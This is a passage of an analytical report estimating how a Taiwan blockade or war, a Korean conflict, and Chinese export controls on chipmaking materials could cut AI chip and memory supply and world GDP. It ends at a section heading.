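A war over Taiwan could stop almost all deliveries of new AI chips outside China within weeks, and deliveries might not recover for years. China might cause much the same disruption without firing on the island, by turning back the ships that bring Taiwan fuel. A war in Korea would leave TSMC's fabs working but cut off most of the memory that AI processors need.

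### What could Arizona and Japan replace?

Taiwan has 62% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors, according to Bloomberg Economics (2026). Its share of AI chips is even higher because of TSMC's near-monopoly.

Handel Jones, who runs the research firm International Business Strategies, estimates that TSMC's fab in Arizona makes about 30,000 wafers a month, compared with 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month in Taiwan. He gave these figures to The New York Times, as reported by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN in *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片* (2026). Jones puts Arizona at 10% to 12% of TSMC's total supply, with technology about two generations behind Taiwan's best.

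Arizona could do more for AI than that share suggests, because most advanced wafers go into phones and ordinary computers. Apple alone is getting more than 100 million chips from the Arizona fab in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). In an emergency, the US government could press TSMC to make only AI processors there. Suppose each wafer yields 40 working dies (the pieces of silicon cut from it) of the size Nvidia uses, and each of Nvidia's Blackwell processors needs two:

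30,000 × 40 ÷ 2 = 600,000 processors a month

If each is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, that would be roughly 40% of the AI compute now delivered worldwide. The figure of 40 dies is a guess, and the fab can't yet make Nvidia's newest designs, which need a more advanced process. Still, wafer supply looks like the smaller problem.

The larger problem is packaging. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reported in July that every Blackwell die made in Arizona still goes to Taiwan to be packaged, and SETN's December report describes the same arrangement. If Taiwan were cut off, Arizona's AI dies would pile up unfinished. Intel and the packaging company Amkor do some advanced packaging elsewhere, but chip designers would have to adapt their products to those lines and test them again. Until they did, Huawei would be the only large source of new AI chips.

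TSMC began early construction on an Arizona packaging plant in 2026, and TrendForce reports that the company plans to have it running by 2029. Amkor is building a packaging campus nearby that will also serve TSMC.

The fabs also take years to build. TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 and reached volume production in late 2024. It plans to start volume production at the second fab in the second half of 2027 and at the third by the end of the decade. According to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), equipment was due to start arriving at the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and at the third in September 2027. TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab on December 4 but gave no production date. Taiwan's rules also require TSMC's overseas fabs to stay at least one generation behind its fabs in Taiwan.

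Japan can replace very little of the lost supply so far. TSMC's first fab there, in Kumamoto, makes specialty chips rather than leading AI processors. TrendForce reported that TSMC had begun building a second fab by October 2025, but that the opening date would depend on demand.

### Eleven days of gas

Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy, according to *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. Natural gas produces 50.6% of the island's electricity and coal another 31.2%. In February 2026 Taiwan had five months of oil in storage but only 11 days of natural gas, according to official figures in SETN's *封鎖啟示錄*.

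Taiwan soon had to manage without one of its main gas suppliers. Iran's war with the United States and Israel closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for gas from Qatar, which normally provides roughly a third of Taiwan's supply. In June Taiwan's state importer, CPC, hoped to receive Qatari cargoes again from early September if the strait reopened in time, according to Liu (2026), in *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*. (The closure also cut off helium, which fabs need.)

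Taiwan's domestic energy supply was stable at the end of July and consumers had noticed little, although the government brought forward its winter fuel planning after the Middle East conflict spread to the Red Sea (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*). Maintaining supply was expensive, and the government proposed a record supplementary budget of $19.8 billion, nearly 70% of it for energy subsidies and investment, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*.

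Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, warned that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economy ministry dismissed the warning and said the chip industry was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The Hormuz closure only partly supports the ministry's view, because Taiwan got through it while tankers from other countries could still dock. A blockade would keep those tankers out even if Taiwan offered to pay more.

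### A customs quarantine

The mildest form of pressure would be a quarantine. China's coast guard would announce that ships bound for Taiwan must submit to Chinese inspection and would present this as ordinary law enforcement. Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, pointed out at CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that a blockade is an act of war but a quarantine is not. This distinction would make it harder for other countries to agree on a response to a quarantine.

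Commercial shipping would be disrupted first. If China seized even a few ships, most shipowners would probably stop sailing to Taiwan within days. Inspections alone might only delay cargo.

Taiwan could export chips by air much more easily than it could import fuel that way. A month's production of advanced chips in Taiwan is 300,000 wafers. At about 130 grams each, they weigh less than 40 tons without their boxes, and one or two large cargo planes could probably carry them. Planes can't bring in enough gas to run a power grid. If China interfered only with ships, TSMC could keep exporting until it ran short of electricity or chemicals. Bloomberg Economics thinks China would probably patrol the air too, and might make planes land in China for inspection.

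An "energy quarantine" could halve Taiwan's power generation within weeks and force its leaders to choose between powering hospitals and powering chipmakers, according to a report by the analysts Craig Singleton and Mark Montgomery that Fox News covered. If the quarantine ended before power ran that short, the fabs might keep running throughout, and suppliers could clear the delayed cargo in a few weeks.

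### A blockade

In a blockade, China would use its navy and air force to stop ships. *Lights Out?* (Cancian and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed public study, describes 26 war games run for CSIS and set in 2028. In 21 games, the researchers fixed how far each side could escalate, from boarding merchant ships to bombing bases in other countries. In the other five, the players decided. Each game simulated up to 20 weeks, and for each week the researchers calculated how many merchant ships were available, how many reached Taiwan and how much electricity the island could generate.

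In a war game simulating a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, the island ran out of gas after about ten days in every scenario. Without new supplies, coal lasted seven weeks and oil lasted 20 weeks. If no supplies got through, electricity production fell to 20% of normal in the ninth week, a level at which all manufacturing stops, including chipmaking, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025).

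Fabs might stop well before the ninth week, depending on how the government rationed power. TSMC uses about a tenth of Taiwan's electricity. If supply fell to half its normal level, TSMC's fabs would need a fifth of what remained, which the government might accept because chips are its best means of keeping foreign support. At 20% of normal supply, the fabs would need half of what remained, and CSIS calculates that 20% is only enough for emergency services. Fabs also need imported chemicals and spare parts, so some production lines could stop even with guaranteed power.

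The outcome depended heavily on whether American forces took part. Without them, Chinese submarines and mines destroyed 40% of the ships heading for Taiwan, even when Taiwan's military made its greatest effort. When the United States did intervene, convoys kept the island supplied in most scenarios. In one game, electricity fell to 35% of normal, then recovered fully within the 20 weeks, but the United States and Taiwan lost more than 100 merchant ships. In the worst game Defense News describes, they lost 153 merchant ships and 33 warships, and Taiwan could still meet only 24% of its electricity demand.

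The researchers chose the scenarios to cover a wide range, so the share of games that went badly isn't the probability that a real blockade would go badly. The fuel figures are more reliable because they depend mainly on how much fuel Taiwan stores and burns. Official data from 2026 give almost the same figure for gas.

A full blockade would affect AI companies quickly. Bloomberg Economics expects it to run down the world's chip inventories within weeks. Recovery could begin once the blockade ended, but exports might take months to restart if the fabs had stood idle. Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, needed about six weeks to return to normal after a winter storm cut its power in February 2021, and restarting many fabs after a war could take longer.

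A leading-edge wafer spends roughly three months in the fab. If a blockade stopped production for two months and ruined the unfinished wafers, and restarting took another month, customers would go about six months without new chips. If engineers could save the unfinished wafers, the gap would be closer to three months.

### Bombardment

During a blockade, China could also attack Taiwan with missiles and aircraft, without landing troops. Electricity would again be the first serious problem, and Taiwan could lose it within hours instead of weeks. At the CSIS launch, Matthew Cancian, who co-wrote the report, compared such a campaign with Russia's attacks on Ukraine's grid. He noted that Ukraine has far more territory and, unlike Taiwan, can bring in supplies over land.

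Bloomberg Economics thinks some damage to the fabs may be unavoidable even if no one attacks them deliberately, because many military targets are close to industrial areas. The machines in a fab need very clean air, stable power and almost no vibration, so a near miss could stop production even if the building looked undamaged. Many engineers would probably stay at home, or leave Taiwan if they could.

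Recovery from an attack would take much longer than recovery from a blockade. If only the power grid were damaged, the fabs might wait months for temporary repairs, or years for large new transformers. If bombs destroyed the fabs, TSMC would have to rebuild them and buy new machines. ASML builds only a few dozen EUV machines a year, and its other customers would want them too. TSMC's Arizona project took more than four years to reach volume production in peacetime, although the company builds faster in Taiwan.

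### Invasion

*The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), an earlier CSIS study, describes 24 runs of a war game in which China invades Taiwan in 2026. In most of them, Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the landing but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Taiwan stayed independent but was left without electricity or basic services.

The study focused on ships, aircraft and troops and did not estimate the damage to chip plants. Even its favorable outcomes would severely disrupt the supply of AI chips, because TSMC would have to restart in a country that first needed to restore water, power and ports for 23 million people.

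A Chinese victory might not restore the chip supply either. TSMC's fabs depend on Dutch, Japanese and American machines, and on the foreign engineers and spare parts that keep them working. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories inoperable for this reason. Bloomberg Economics says that if China took over Taiwan's chip industry, Washington might extend its export controls to the island. Buyers in the United States could then wait for chip production in Arizona to expand, while China tried to run a damaged industry without its usual suppliers.

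### What would the world economy lose?

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year. That is 9.6% of the world's gross domestic product (GDP), a larger loss than the 2007–09 financial crisis or the Covid-19 pandemic caused. The estimate combines the effects of lost chips, lost trade and falling financial markets. Bloomberg Economics also modeled a year-long blockade.

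| Loss in the first year | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Output of advanced electronics | 60% | 75% outside China |
| Output of other goods that use chips | 30% | 65% outside China |
| World GDP | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| Taiwan's GDP | 12.5% | 40% |
| China's GDP | 8.9% | 11% |
| US GDP | 3.2% | 6.6% |

The 40% figure for Taiwan is an assumption based on other modern wars. South Korea would lose an estimated 23% in a war, twice China's loss, because of its electronics industry and disrupted shipping.

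In the model, factories cut output in line with the fall in chip supply. Actual output could fall less if manufacturers use stockpiles or save scarce chips for their most valuable products, or more, because a single missing chip can stop a whole production line. If every industry that depends on chips came to a halt, the war would cost more than 15% of world GDP. The economists think a war would more plausibly last a few months than a year. But their US figure leaves out the loss of Chinese minerals and magnets, and they warn that the end of the AI boom could cause a deeper market crash than the model predicts.

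Bloomberg gave another estimate, about $10 trillion, in January 2024. thepublic.info's *A potential war by China over Taiwan* attributes to the same economists an estimate that world GDP would fall by more than 8%. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about how long a war would last and what would survive it.

Bloomberg Economics does not estimate the loss of AI compute separately. Its closest figure, a 75% fall in advanced electronics, probably understates that loss, because buyers of AI chips, unlike phone makers, have almost no other suppliers. If chips could not be packaged outside Taiwan, the supply of new AI chips outside China could fall by well over 90%.

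### Does the world's need for chips protect Taiwan?

Many Taiwanese politicians and foreign analysts, including Tsai Ing-wen when she was Taiwan's president, have called the chip industry a "silicon shield" that protects Taiwan from attack. The argument is that China would hurt itself by attacking an industry that its own factories depend on, and that the United States would have a strong reason to defend Taiwan. Bloomberg's 2024 analysis, republished in The Columbian as *Xi, Biden and the $10 trillion cost of war over Taiwan*, similarly argued that the total cost of a war would be high enough to give every side a strong incentive to avoid a crisis.

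The economic part of the argument is sound, since an 11% fall in GDP would be a disaster for China. But a government may accept a disaster for something it values more, as Russia did when it invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite its profitable gas trade with Europe. Every Chinese leader since Mao has made unification a central goal, and Bloomberg Economics thinks Beijing could attack despite the risks if it believed Taiwan was about to separate permanently. It also thinks fear of a failed invasion restrains Beijing at least as much as the economic damage does.

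The fear of losing Taiwan's chips may deter China less for AI chips than for chips in general. US export controls have already kept many of the best AI chips out of China, so it has fewer to lose. Bloomberg Economics expects a wartime chip shortage to cut Chinese manufacturing by 30%, compared with 65% to 75% elsewhere. A Chinese government that feared an American superintelligence might see the loss of Taiwan's fabs as an advantage.

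A war over Taiwan or Korea would give China only a limited advantage in AI chips, because the United States already has a large lead in installed chips. If Huawei kept producing at its current rate and no one else delivered any chips, China would need about 11 years to match the chips already installed in the United States. Huawei would try to raise its output well above the current rate, but a war would also disrupt its supplies.

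As TSMC expands production in Arizona, the United States will have less to lose if Taiwan falls, which worries many Taiwanese. President Trump has already questioned why Americans should defend the island. But production in Arizona has changed little so far. Jones told The New York Times that it helps but can't greatly alter the situation, and the AI chips made there still have to be finished in Taiwan.

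### Would anyone destroy the fabs on purpose?

In 2021 two American scholars, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded, to make the island less worth conquering. Two years later US congressman Seth Moulton mentioned a similar idea, that the United States might destroy the fabs, and Taiwan's defense minister replied that his armed forces wouldn't tolerate such an attack. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the most advanced chipmaking machines remotely.

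Demolishing TSMC's fabs would achieve little that an invasion wouldn't do anyway. If the fabs can't run for long without foreign parts and engineers, the United States and its partners can keep China from using them by withholding both. Disabling the machines remotely would have the same effect sooner and might leave them repairable if Taiwan won. Blowing up the fabs would destroy Taiwan's main industry and delay the recovery of AI chip production by years, even after a successful defense.

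The threat also probably wouldn't deter China. Beijing has claimed Taiwan since long before TSMC existed, so losing the fabs wouldn't remove its main reason for wanting the island. The threat might, however, make Taiwanese voters question how committed their allies were to defending them.

### Korea and the supply of memory

SK Hynix and Samsung, which supply about five-sixths of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), have their main South Korean memory plants roughly 70 to 150 kilometers from the North Korean border. The plants are well within range of North Korea's missiles but beyond the reach of most of its artillery. Like Taiwan, South Korea depends on imported fuel.

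If both companies stopped deliveries while TSMC kept working, AI chip production would fall to about a sixth of normal once memory stocks ran out, which might take a month or two. That would be nearly as severe as losing Taiwan's packaging. Chip designers could stretch the remaining memory by putting less of it beside each processor, but this would make the chips worse at running large models.

Recovery might be easier after a war in Korea than after one over Taiwan, because TSMC could keep making processors and store them until memory was available again. But packaging would limit how fast it could catch up. If its packaging lines could run 20% above their normal rate, TSMC would need two and a half years to clear a six-month backlog. If bombs had destroyed the memory plants, the memory makers would first have to rebuild them.

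The Taiwanese and Korean risks are linked. A war over Taiwan would disrupt Korean ports, and Micron, the third supplier of high-bandwidth memory, makes much of its memory in Taiwan. A buyer who keeps Micron as a second supplier in case of war in Korea may therefore lose that backup in a war over Taiwan.

### How likely is a conflict over Taiwan?

In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics considered five paths for relations between China and Taiwan over the next five years. It judged both a war and a total blockade unlikely, though it thought the risk of conflict was rising. It considered a further increase in tension most likely, with low-level clashes or growing Chinese interference with traffic around the island. Shipments of AI chips would probably continue in that case, and Bloomberg estimated that the tension would cost the world economy about 0.2% of GDP in the first year.

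US intelligence agencies judged in their annual threat assessment of March 2026 that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. The year 2027 drew attention because American officials said Xi Jinping had told his army to be ready by then. An order to be ready isn't a decision to attack, and Swift argues that the date received too much attention. Cancian and colleagues take no position on how likely Chinese military action is, although they describe a war with China as unlikely.

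None of these judgments includes a numerical probability, and readers can interpret "low" very differently. If it means 1% over five years, the yearly chance is about 0.2%, whereas 15% over the same period works out to about 3.2% a year, or 16 times as high. A company deciding how much to spend on a second source of packaging could reasonably reach opposite conclusions from those two figures.

Prediction markets often estimate the chance that China will invade Taiwan by a certain date. A blockade wouldn't count as an invasion, but it could still stop Taiwan's chip fabs in about nine weeks. The chance of losing Taiwan's chips must therefore be higher than the chance of an invasion.

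## How far can export restrictions on materials cut chip production?

Export restrictions have made some chipmaking materials scarce and extremely expensive, but no maker of AI processors has publicly reported losing production because of them. The most disruptive restriction of recent years was on finished chips, and it stopped production at car factories.

How much chip production an export restriction cuts depends on how long the buyer's stocks last and how soon someone else can supply the material or a substitute. The restriction removes one material and leaves the buyer free to look for it elsewhere, whereas a blockade of Taiwan would cut off nearly every import at once.

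### How a license can work like a ban

China refines most of the world's supply of several metals that chipmakers need, and it controls their export mainly through licenses. Its rules class these metals as dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A Chinese exporter has to tell the Ministry of Commerce who will use the metal and for what. The ministry can approve, refuse or delay the application.

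A government can use delays to gain leverage without an open dispute, because it can speed up or slow down export approvals without announcing a new policy. China's gallium exports to countries other than the United States fell from more than 15 tons in October 2025 to three kilograms in April 2026 (AsiaOne, *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say*, 2026). Japan received no gallium from China for four months (Nurmamat, *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*, 2026).

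Even an export license doesn't guarantee delivery. Some Chinese suppliers hold back licensed shipments of yttrium, a rare earth, because they fear the buyer will pass the material on to a forbidden user, according to 王 (2026) in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*. China sent the United States about 60 tons of yttrium oxide in March 2026, none in May or June, and some in July.

China's rules also apply to companies abroad. In July 2026 the ministry banned sales of dual-use goods to 14 organizations in the European Union and barred foreign companies from supplying them with dual-use goods that originate in China, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026). One of the 14 is InPACT, a French maker of indium phosphide wafers. Lasers made from this material send data through optical fibers in data centers.

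The ministry can't easily punish a metal trader in another country, but it can refuse to license any more sales to that trader. Since July 1 it has also offered rewards for tips about violations, including shipments through third countries, according to Global Times' *China improves reporting system for strategic mineral export control violations* (2026).

### Why a few tons matter

China's net exports of gallium were 159 tons in 2022, according to *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (Nassar and colleagues, 2024), a US Geological Survey (USGS) study. At a few hundred dollars a kilogram, these exports were worth less than $100 million. But a factory that makes gallium chips can't run without gallium, so it will pay almost any price for the small amount it needs.

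Higher prices don't bring much more gallium or germanium to market, because both are by-products. Most gallium comes from the liquid in which refineries dissolve bauxite to make alumina, the raw material for aluminum. Germanium comes from zinc smelting residues and coal ash. An alumina refinery earns almost nothing from gallium, so it won't process more bauxite just because gallium prices rise. It could recover more gallium from the bauxite it already processes, since most of the gallium in mined ore goes to waste, but installing the equipment usually takes years.

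Nassar and colleagues estimate that gallium has a short-run supply elasticity of 0.40, which means that a 1% rise in price increases output by about 0.4%. If the price doubles, output grows by only about a third:

2^0.40 ≈ 1.32

Refining is the obstacle for rare earths. These 17 metals occur mixed together and are difficult to separate to the purity that chipmakers need. The consultancy CRU estimates that China has about 99% of the world's capacity to separate the heavier ones, including yttrium. Even ore mined in Myanmar goes to China for processing.

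Needing only small quantities also helps chipmakers, who can keep a year's supply in a storeroom and outbid almost every other buyer in a shortage. In November 2026 yttrium oxide cost about $1,150 a kilogram in Europe, 125 times the Chinese price. If coating the parts of an etching machine took one kilogram, the higher price would add a little over $1,100 to a machine that costs millions. Makers of ordinary ceramics would have to give up yttrium long before chipmakers did, so a huge price increase doesn't by itself mean that chip production is about to fall.

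### Which materials matter to AI chips?

China makes 99% of the world's primary (non-recycled) gallium, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2026). The germanium figure below is older, from CSIS's *Critical Minerals and the U.S.-China Chip War* (2023). The shares for antimony and tungsten are rough. CRU's estimate covers all the rare earths in the table.

| Material | Use in chips, tools or data centers | China's share | Possible substitutes | Importance to AI chips |
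|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Power and radio chips; lasers | 99% of primary output | Silicon, for some power chips | Indirect |
| Germanium | Layers in advanced transistors; optical fiber | 67% of raw output | Few in transistors; other fiber designs | Direct, in tiny amounts |
| Antimony | Flame retardants; backup batteries; some silicon wafers | About half of mining or more | Other retardants; lithium batteries | Low |
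| Tungsten | Contacts and wiring inside chips | About 80% of mining | Molybdenum, in some layers | Direct |
| Yttrium | Protective coatings in etching machines | 99% of separation | Alumina, which wears faster | Direct, through the machines |
| Dysprosium and terbium | Heat-resistant magnets in motors | 99% of separation | Other magnets; larger motors | Indirect |
| Erbium | Amplifiers on long fiber links | 99% of separation | Other types of amplifier | Low |

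Export restrictions on yttrium and tungsten are the most likely to affect the production of AI processors. Etching machines carve circuits with plasma, an electrically charged gas that also wears away the machine's parts. Those parts need a tough coating, often yttrium oxide, or particles flake off them, land on the wafer and ruin chips.

Fabs deposit tungsten using tungsten hexafluoride (WF₆) gas. The gas's price had reportedly risen by more than 200% by June 2026, ahead of planned output cuts in Japan (Read, 2026, *Key Semiconductor Gas WF₆ Prices Reportedly Surge Over 200% as Supply Tightens*). China's licensing of tungsten exports is probably one cause.

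Gallium gets more attention than either, but AI processors and their memory are silicon chips, so a gallium shortage would mainly affect the equipment around them, such as efficient power converters and the lasers in optical links. It would do more harm to makers of phones, radar and LED lighting than to AI companies. Antimony matters least to AI, since data centers can use batteries and flame retardants made without it.

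### China's controls since 2023

In July 2023 China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licenses from that August. In December 2024 it banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and some superhard materials to the United States, in response to American controls on advanced chips. It began requiring export licenses for tungsten in February 2025 and, that April, for seven rare earths, including yttrium, dysprosium and terbium.

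The October 2025 rules went much further, adding five more rare earths, including erbium, and covering products made in other countries. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese license to export a product if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. For a $5 million etching machine, the threshold would have been $5,000. Just over four kilograms of yttrium oxide would have reached it at November's European price, compared with nearly 550 kilograms at the Chinese price. The shortage China created could therefore have brought more products under the rule, depending on how officials valued the material.

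The October rules also required a case-by-case review if the rare earths were for making or developing advanced chips. The review covered processors made with 14-nanometer or finer technology, memory with 256 or more layers, and the machines that make either. The processor category includes practically all leading AI chips. The layer count refers to flash storage, so the rules didn't directly name high-bandwidth memory.

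China suspended the October rules for a year after President Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea that autumn. The provisions on foreign products had not yet taken effect. In November 2026 China extended the suspension by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also extended a separate suspension of the ban on sales to the United States, as Global Times reported in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

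| Measure | Began | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US | December 2024 | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use sales to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Licenses for tungsten | February 2025 | In force |
| Licenses for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
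| Rules on five more rare earths and on foreign products | October 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that China has kept its April 2025 license requirements throughout the truce. It has also kept its license requirements for gallium, which is why suspending its ban on gallium exports to the United States changed so little. Chinese customs data showed no gallium metal exports to the United States in the first year of the suspension. On December 8, 2026, AsiaOne carried a Reuters report that China had approved a first shipment, of less than one ton, around the time Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November.

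The supply of rare earths also depends on the buyer's country. In June 2026, China's shipments of rare earths and related products to the United States were 49% lower than a year earlier and those to Japan were 43.8% lower, while those to the Netherlands were 121% higher, according to China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026). In October, China's Commerce Ministry said it was ready to keep facilitating export licenses for Europe and hoped for favors in return, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026).

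China has meanwhile added restrictions on particular buyers. It tightened controls on exports to Japan in January 2026, after the Japanese prime minister spoke about a possible emergency over Taiwan. In June it restricted exports to ten American organizations, including the rare-earth companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* calls the June restrictions largely symbolic for magnet exports, but a threat to American efforts to build an independent supply chain.

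### Japan and South Korea in 2019

Japan, like China, has restricted exports of chipmaking materials. In July 2019 it began to require a separate license for each shipment of three chemicals to South Korea. Chipmakers need two of them, photoresist to print circuits and hydrogen fluoride to clean and etch wafers. The third, fluorinated polyimide, went mainly into displays. Japan cited security concerns, but the two governments were also in a bitter dispute over compensation for wartime forced labor.

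Chip output did not fall noticeably. Samsung and SK Hynix had some of the materials in stock, and Japan approved its first photoresist shipment about a month after the rule began. Samsung also obtained photoresist from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium. Korean companies learned to purify more hydrogen fluoride at home, and imports of it from Japan fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2020. By the time Japan ended the restrictions in March 2023, its producers had lost much of their Korean business.

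The case is good evidence that chipmakers can adapt to slow licensing, but little evidence of how they would cope with a total ban, because Japan kept granting licenses. Korean chipmakers also continued to buy most of their photoresist from Japan, since a fab can take many months to test a new supplier's product. A short stoppage would have done little harm in 2019 because there was a glut of memory chips, but memory is much scarcer now.

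### Gallium, germanium and yttrium

China's controls on gallium and germanium have raised prices and changed trade routes, but no large chipmaker is publicly known to have cut output for lack of either metal. Gallium outside China cost about 12 times the Chinese price in November 2026. American buyers turned to Canada and Japan, which mostly supply recycled metal. Germanium was easier to replace because China supplied only 23% of US imports, compared with 41% from Belgium, according to USGS's *Germanium* (2026).

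Anyone who can get metal out of China through a third country can profit from price gaps this large. After the ban of December 2024, American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico jumped, although neither is a leading producer. Antimony's average price still more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, according to USGS's *Antimony* (2026). Some of the rise in rare-earth shipments to the Netherlands could also be goods bound for other countries, but the rise might just reflect European demand, since Rotterdam is Europe's largest port.

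Yttrium has come closer to disrupting chip production. In the first nine months of 2026, China's exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell 98% from a year earlier, from 887 tons to 18. Japan bought more from South Korea, the United States and others, but its total imports still fell by about 70%, to 294 tons. The Financial Times warned in October that Japan could run short within months. Japan's economy minister denied it, and outsiders can't check because the government keeps the size of its rare-metal stockpile secret.

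In February, two North American coating companies said the shortage had forced them to pause some production. One saved its remaining stock for large customers such as engine makers and turned away small and foreign buyers. But the Japanese memory maker Kioxia said in November that its production was unaffected. According to *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方* (吳, 2026), it worried that its stocks would run out if the controls lasted.

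A coating shortage would take time to affect a fab, so Kioxia's statement doesn't settle the question. Coated parts wear out gradually, and the companies that make and run the machines keep spares. Ramón Barúa, who runs the rare-earth company Aclara, thinks most yttrium now on sale outside China left the country before the controls began. If he is right, the controls' full effect on chip production won't be clear until that stock runs out.

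The controls have also hurt Chinese toolmakers. In April 2026 the Japanese company Mitsui Kinzoku opened a sales office in Shenyang, China. It planned to buy Chinese yttrium, make it into coating material in Japan and sell that to China's chip equipment industry. By August it had too little yttrium to export any coating material to China.

### Nexperia's missing chips

Output did fall in the case of Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech. Nexperia makes transistors, diodes and other simple chips that often cost only a few cents, and a modern car contains hundreds of them. At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government took powers to block the company's decisions because it feared Wingtech would move production and technology to China. Days later, China banned exports of finished Nexperia chips.

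About 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from an assembly plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Within weeks of China blocking exports from the plant, Honda stopped a car plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. China began allowing exports again in November, but by then Nexperia's European management had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, so the plant lacked European wafers and the European side lacked the chips Dongguan assembled.

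Both halves of Nexperia took many months to recover. The Chinese half started looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025 and had gradually rebuilt its supply chain by September 2026. The European half was still increasing deliveries week by week in July, after months of scarcity, according to *Nexperia fährt Chip-Produktion wieder hoch* (2026). *One Nexperia, two supply chains?* (Li, 2026) described Nexperia's Chinese business as moving further from its European factories. In November, Nexperia sued Wingtech and others for an estimated $2 billion in damages, according to *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (Evertiq, 2026).

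This ban did more damage than the mineral controls because it stopped shipments of a part that carmakers had already designed into their vehicles. Many factories can use the same gallium, but a carmaker has to test a replacement chip before relying on it. The chips were cheap and normally easy to buy, so few carmakers kept large stocks.

AI servers contain similar parts, though no server maker is known to have stopped production over Nexperia. A server earns far more profit than a car, so server makers can outbid carmakers for scarce components. The optical modules that connect AI servers might be a greater weakness. Chinese companies such as Innolight make a large share of them, and a sudden ban on exporting them could delay new data centers sooner than a ban on gallium metal would.

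### What would a complete ban cost the United States?

Nassar and colleagues modeled how US GDP would change if China stopped all net exports of gallium, germanium or both for a year. They first estimated how much metal the rest of the world would have, including from its stocks and spare capacity, and how far prices would rise.

For gallium, supply outside China falls by 39.5% in the model. The price then has to rise until buyers want only the remaining 60.5%. With a demand elasticity of −0.53, that takes a price about 2.6 times as high:

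0.605^(−1 / 0.53) ≈ 2.6

The researchers then used a table of what 405 groups of American industries buy from one another. They assumed that after a shock, companies and consumers try to stay as close as possible to their old pattern of business. A computer therefore searched for the set of industry outputs that required no more metal than was available and made this sum as small as possible:

Σ(z′ − z)² + Σ(y′ − y)² + Σ(v′ − v)²

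Here z is what industries buy from one another, y is what they sell to final users, and v is the value each industry adds, which makes up GDP. Marked symbols are values after the ban. Squaring the differences makes one large change count for more than several small ones, so the model tends to spread the damage.

| Exports stopped | Supply outside China | Price outside China | Loss of US GDP | Low and high cases |
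|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | −39.5% | About 2.6 times as high | $3.1 billion | $1.7–8.2 billion |
| Germanium | −5.5% | 26% higher | $0.4 billion | $0.01–1.1 billion |
| Both | As above | As above | $3.4 billion | $1.7–9.0 billion |

American chipmakers bear 46.5% of the loss from gallium restrictions, or about $1.4 billion. The rest is spread across many industries, including circuit boards, car electronics and computers. Relative to its size, the photographic equipment industry loses the most. Restricting germanium does less harm partly because other countries have larger stocks and more spare capacity. Stocks alone could replace 58% of China's net germanium exports.

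Higher prices cause only about 6% of the gallium loss. Nearly all the rest comes from products that companies can't make because they don't have enough gallium. This supports the view that a buyer should worry more about finding no gallium for sale than about paying 12 times the Chinese price.

A $3.1 billion loss is about 0.013% of US GDP. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war over Taiwan would reduce US GDP by 6.6% in its first year, roughly 500 times as much. The USGS model counts the gallium and germanium that American factories use, but not the shortage of imported devices if foreign factories run out. This omission matters for AI because most AI processors come from Taiwan, and a germanium shortage at TSMC would barely affect the model's estimate.

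The estimate also uses data from 2021 and 2022, before the AI boom raised demand for efficient power chips and fast optical links. But it assumes that China cuts off every country. A ban on exports to the United States alone should cost less, as long as Americans can buy from third countries. The 12-fold price gap of November 2026 is much wider than the model's 2.6-fold increase, which suggests that buyers are less flexible than the model assumes or that demand has grown. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the gap is between prices in two places and the increase is between prices at two dates.

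### Do the controls wear out?

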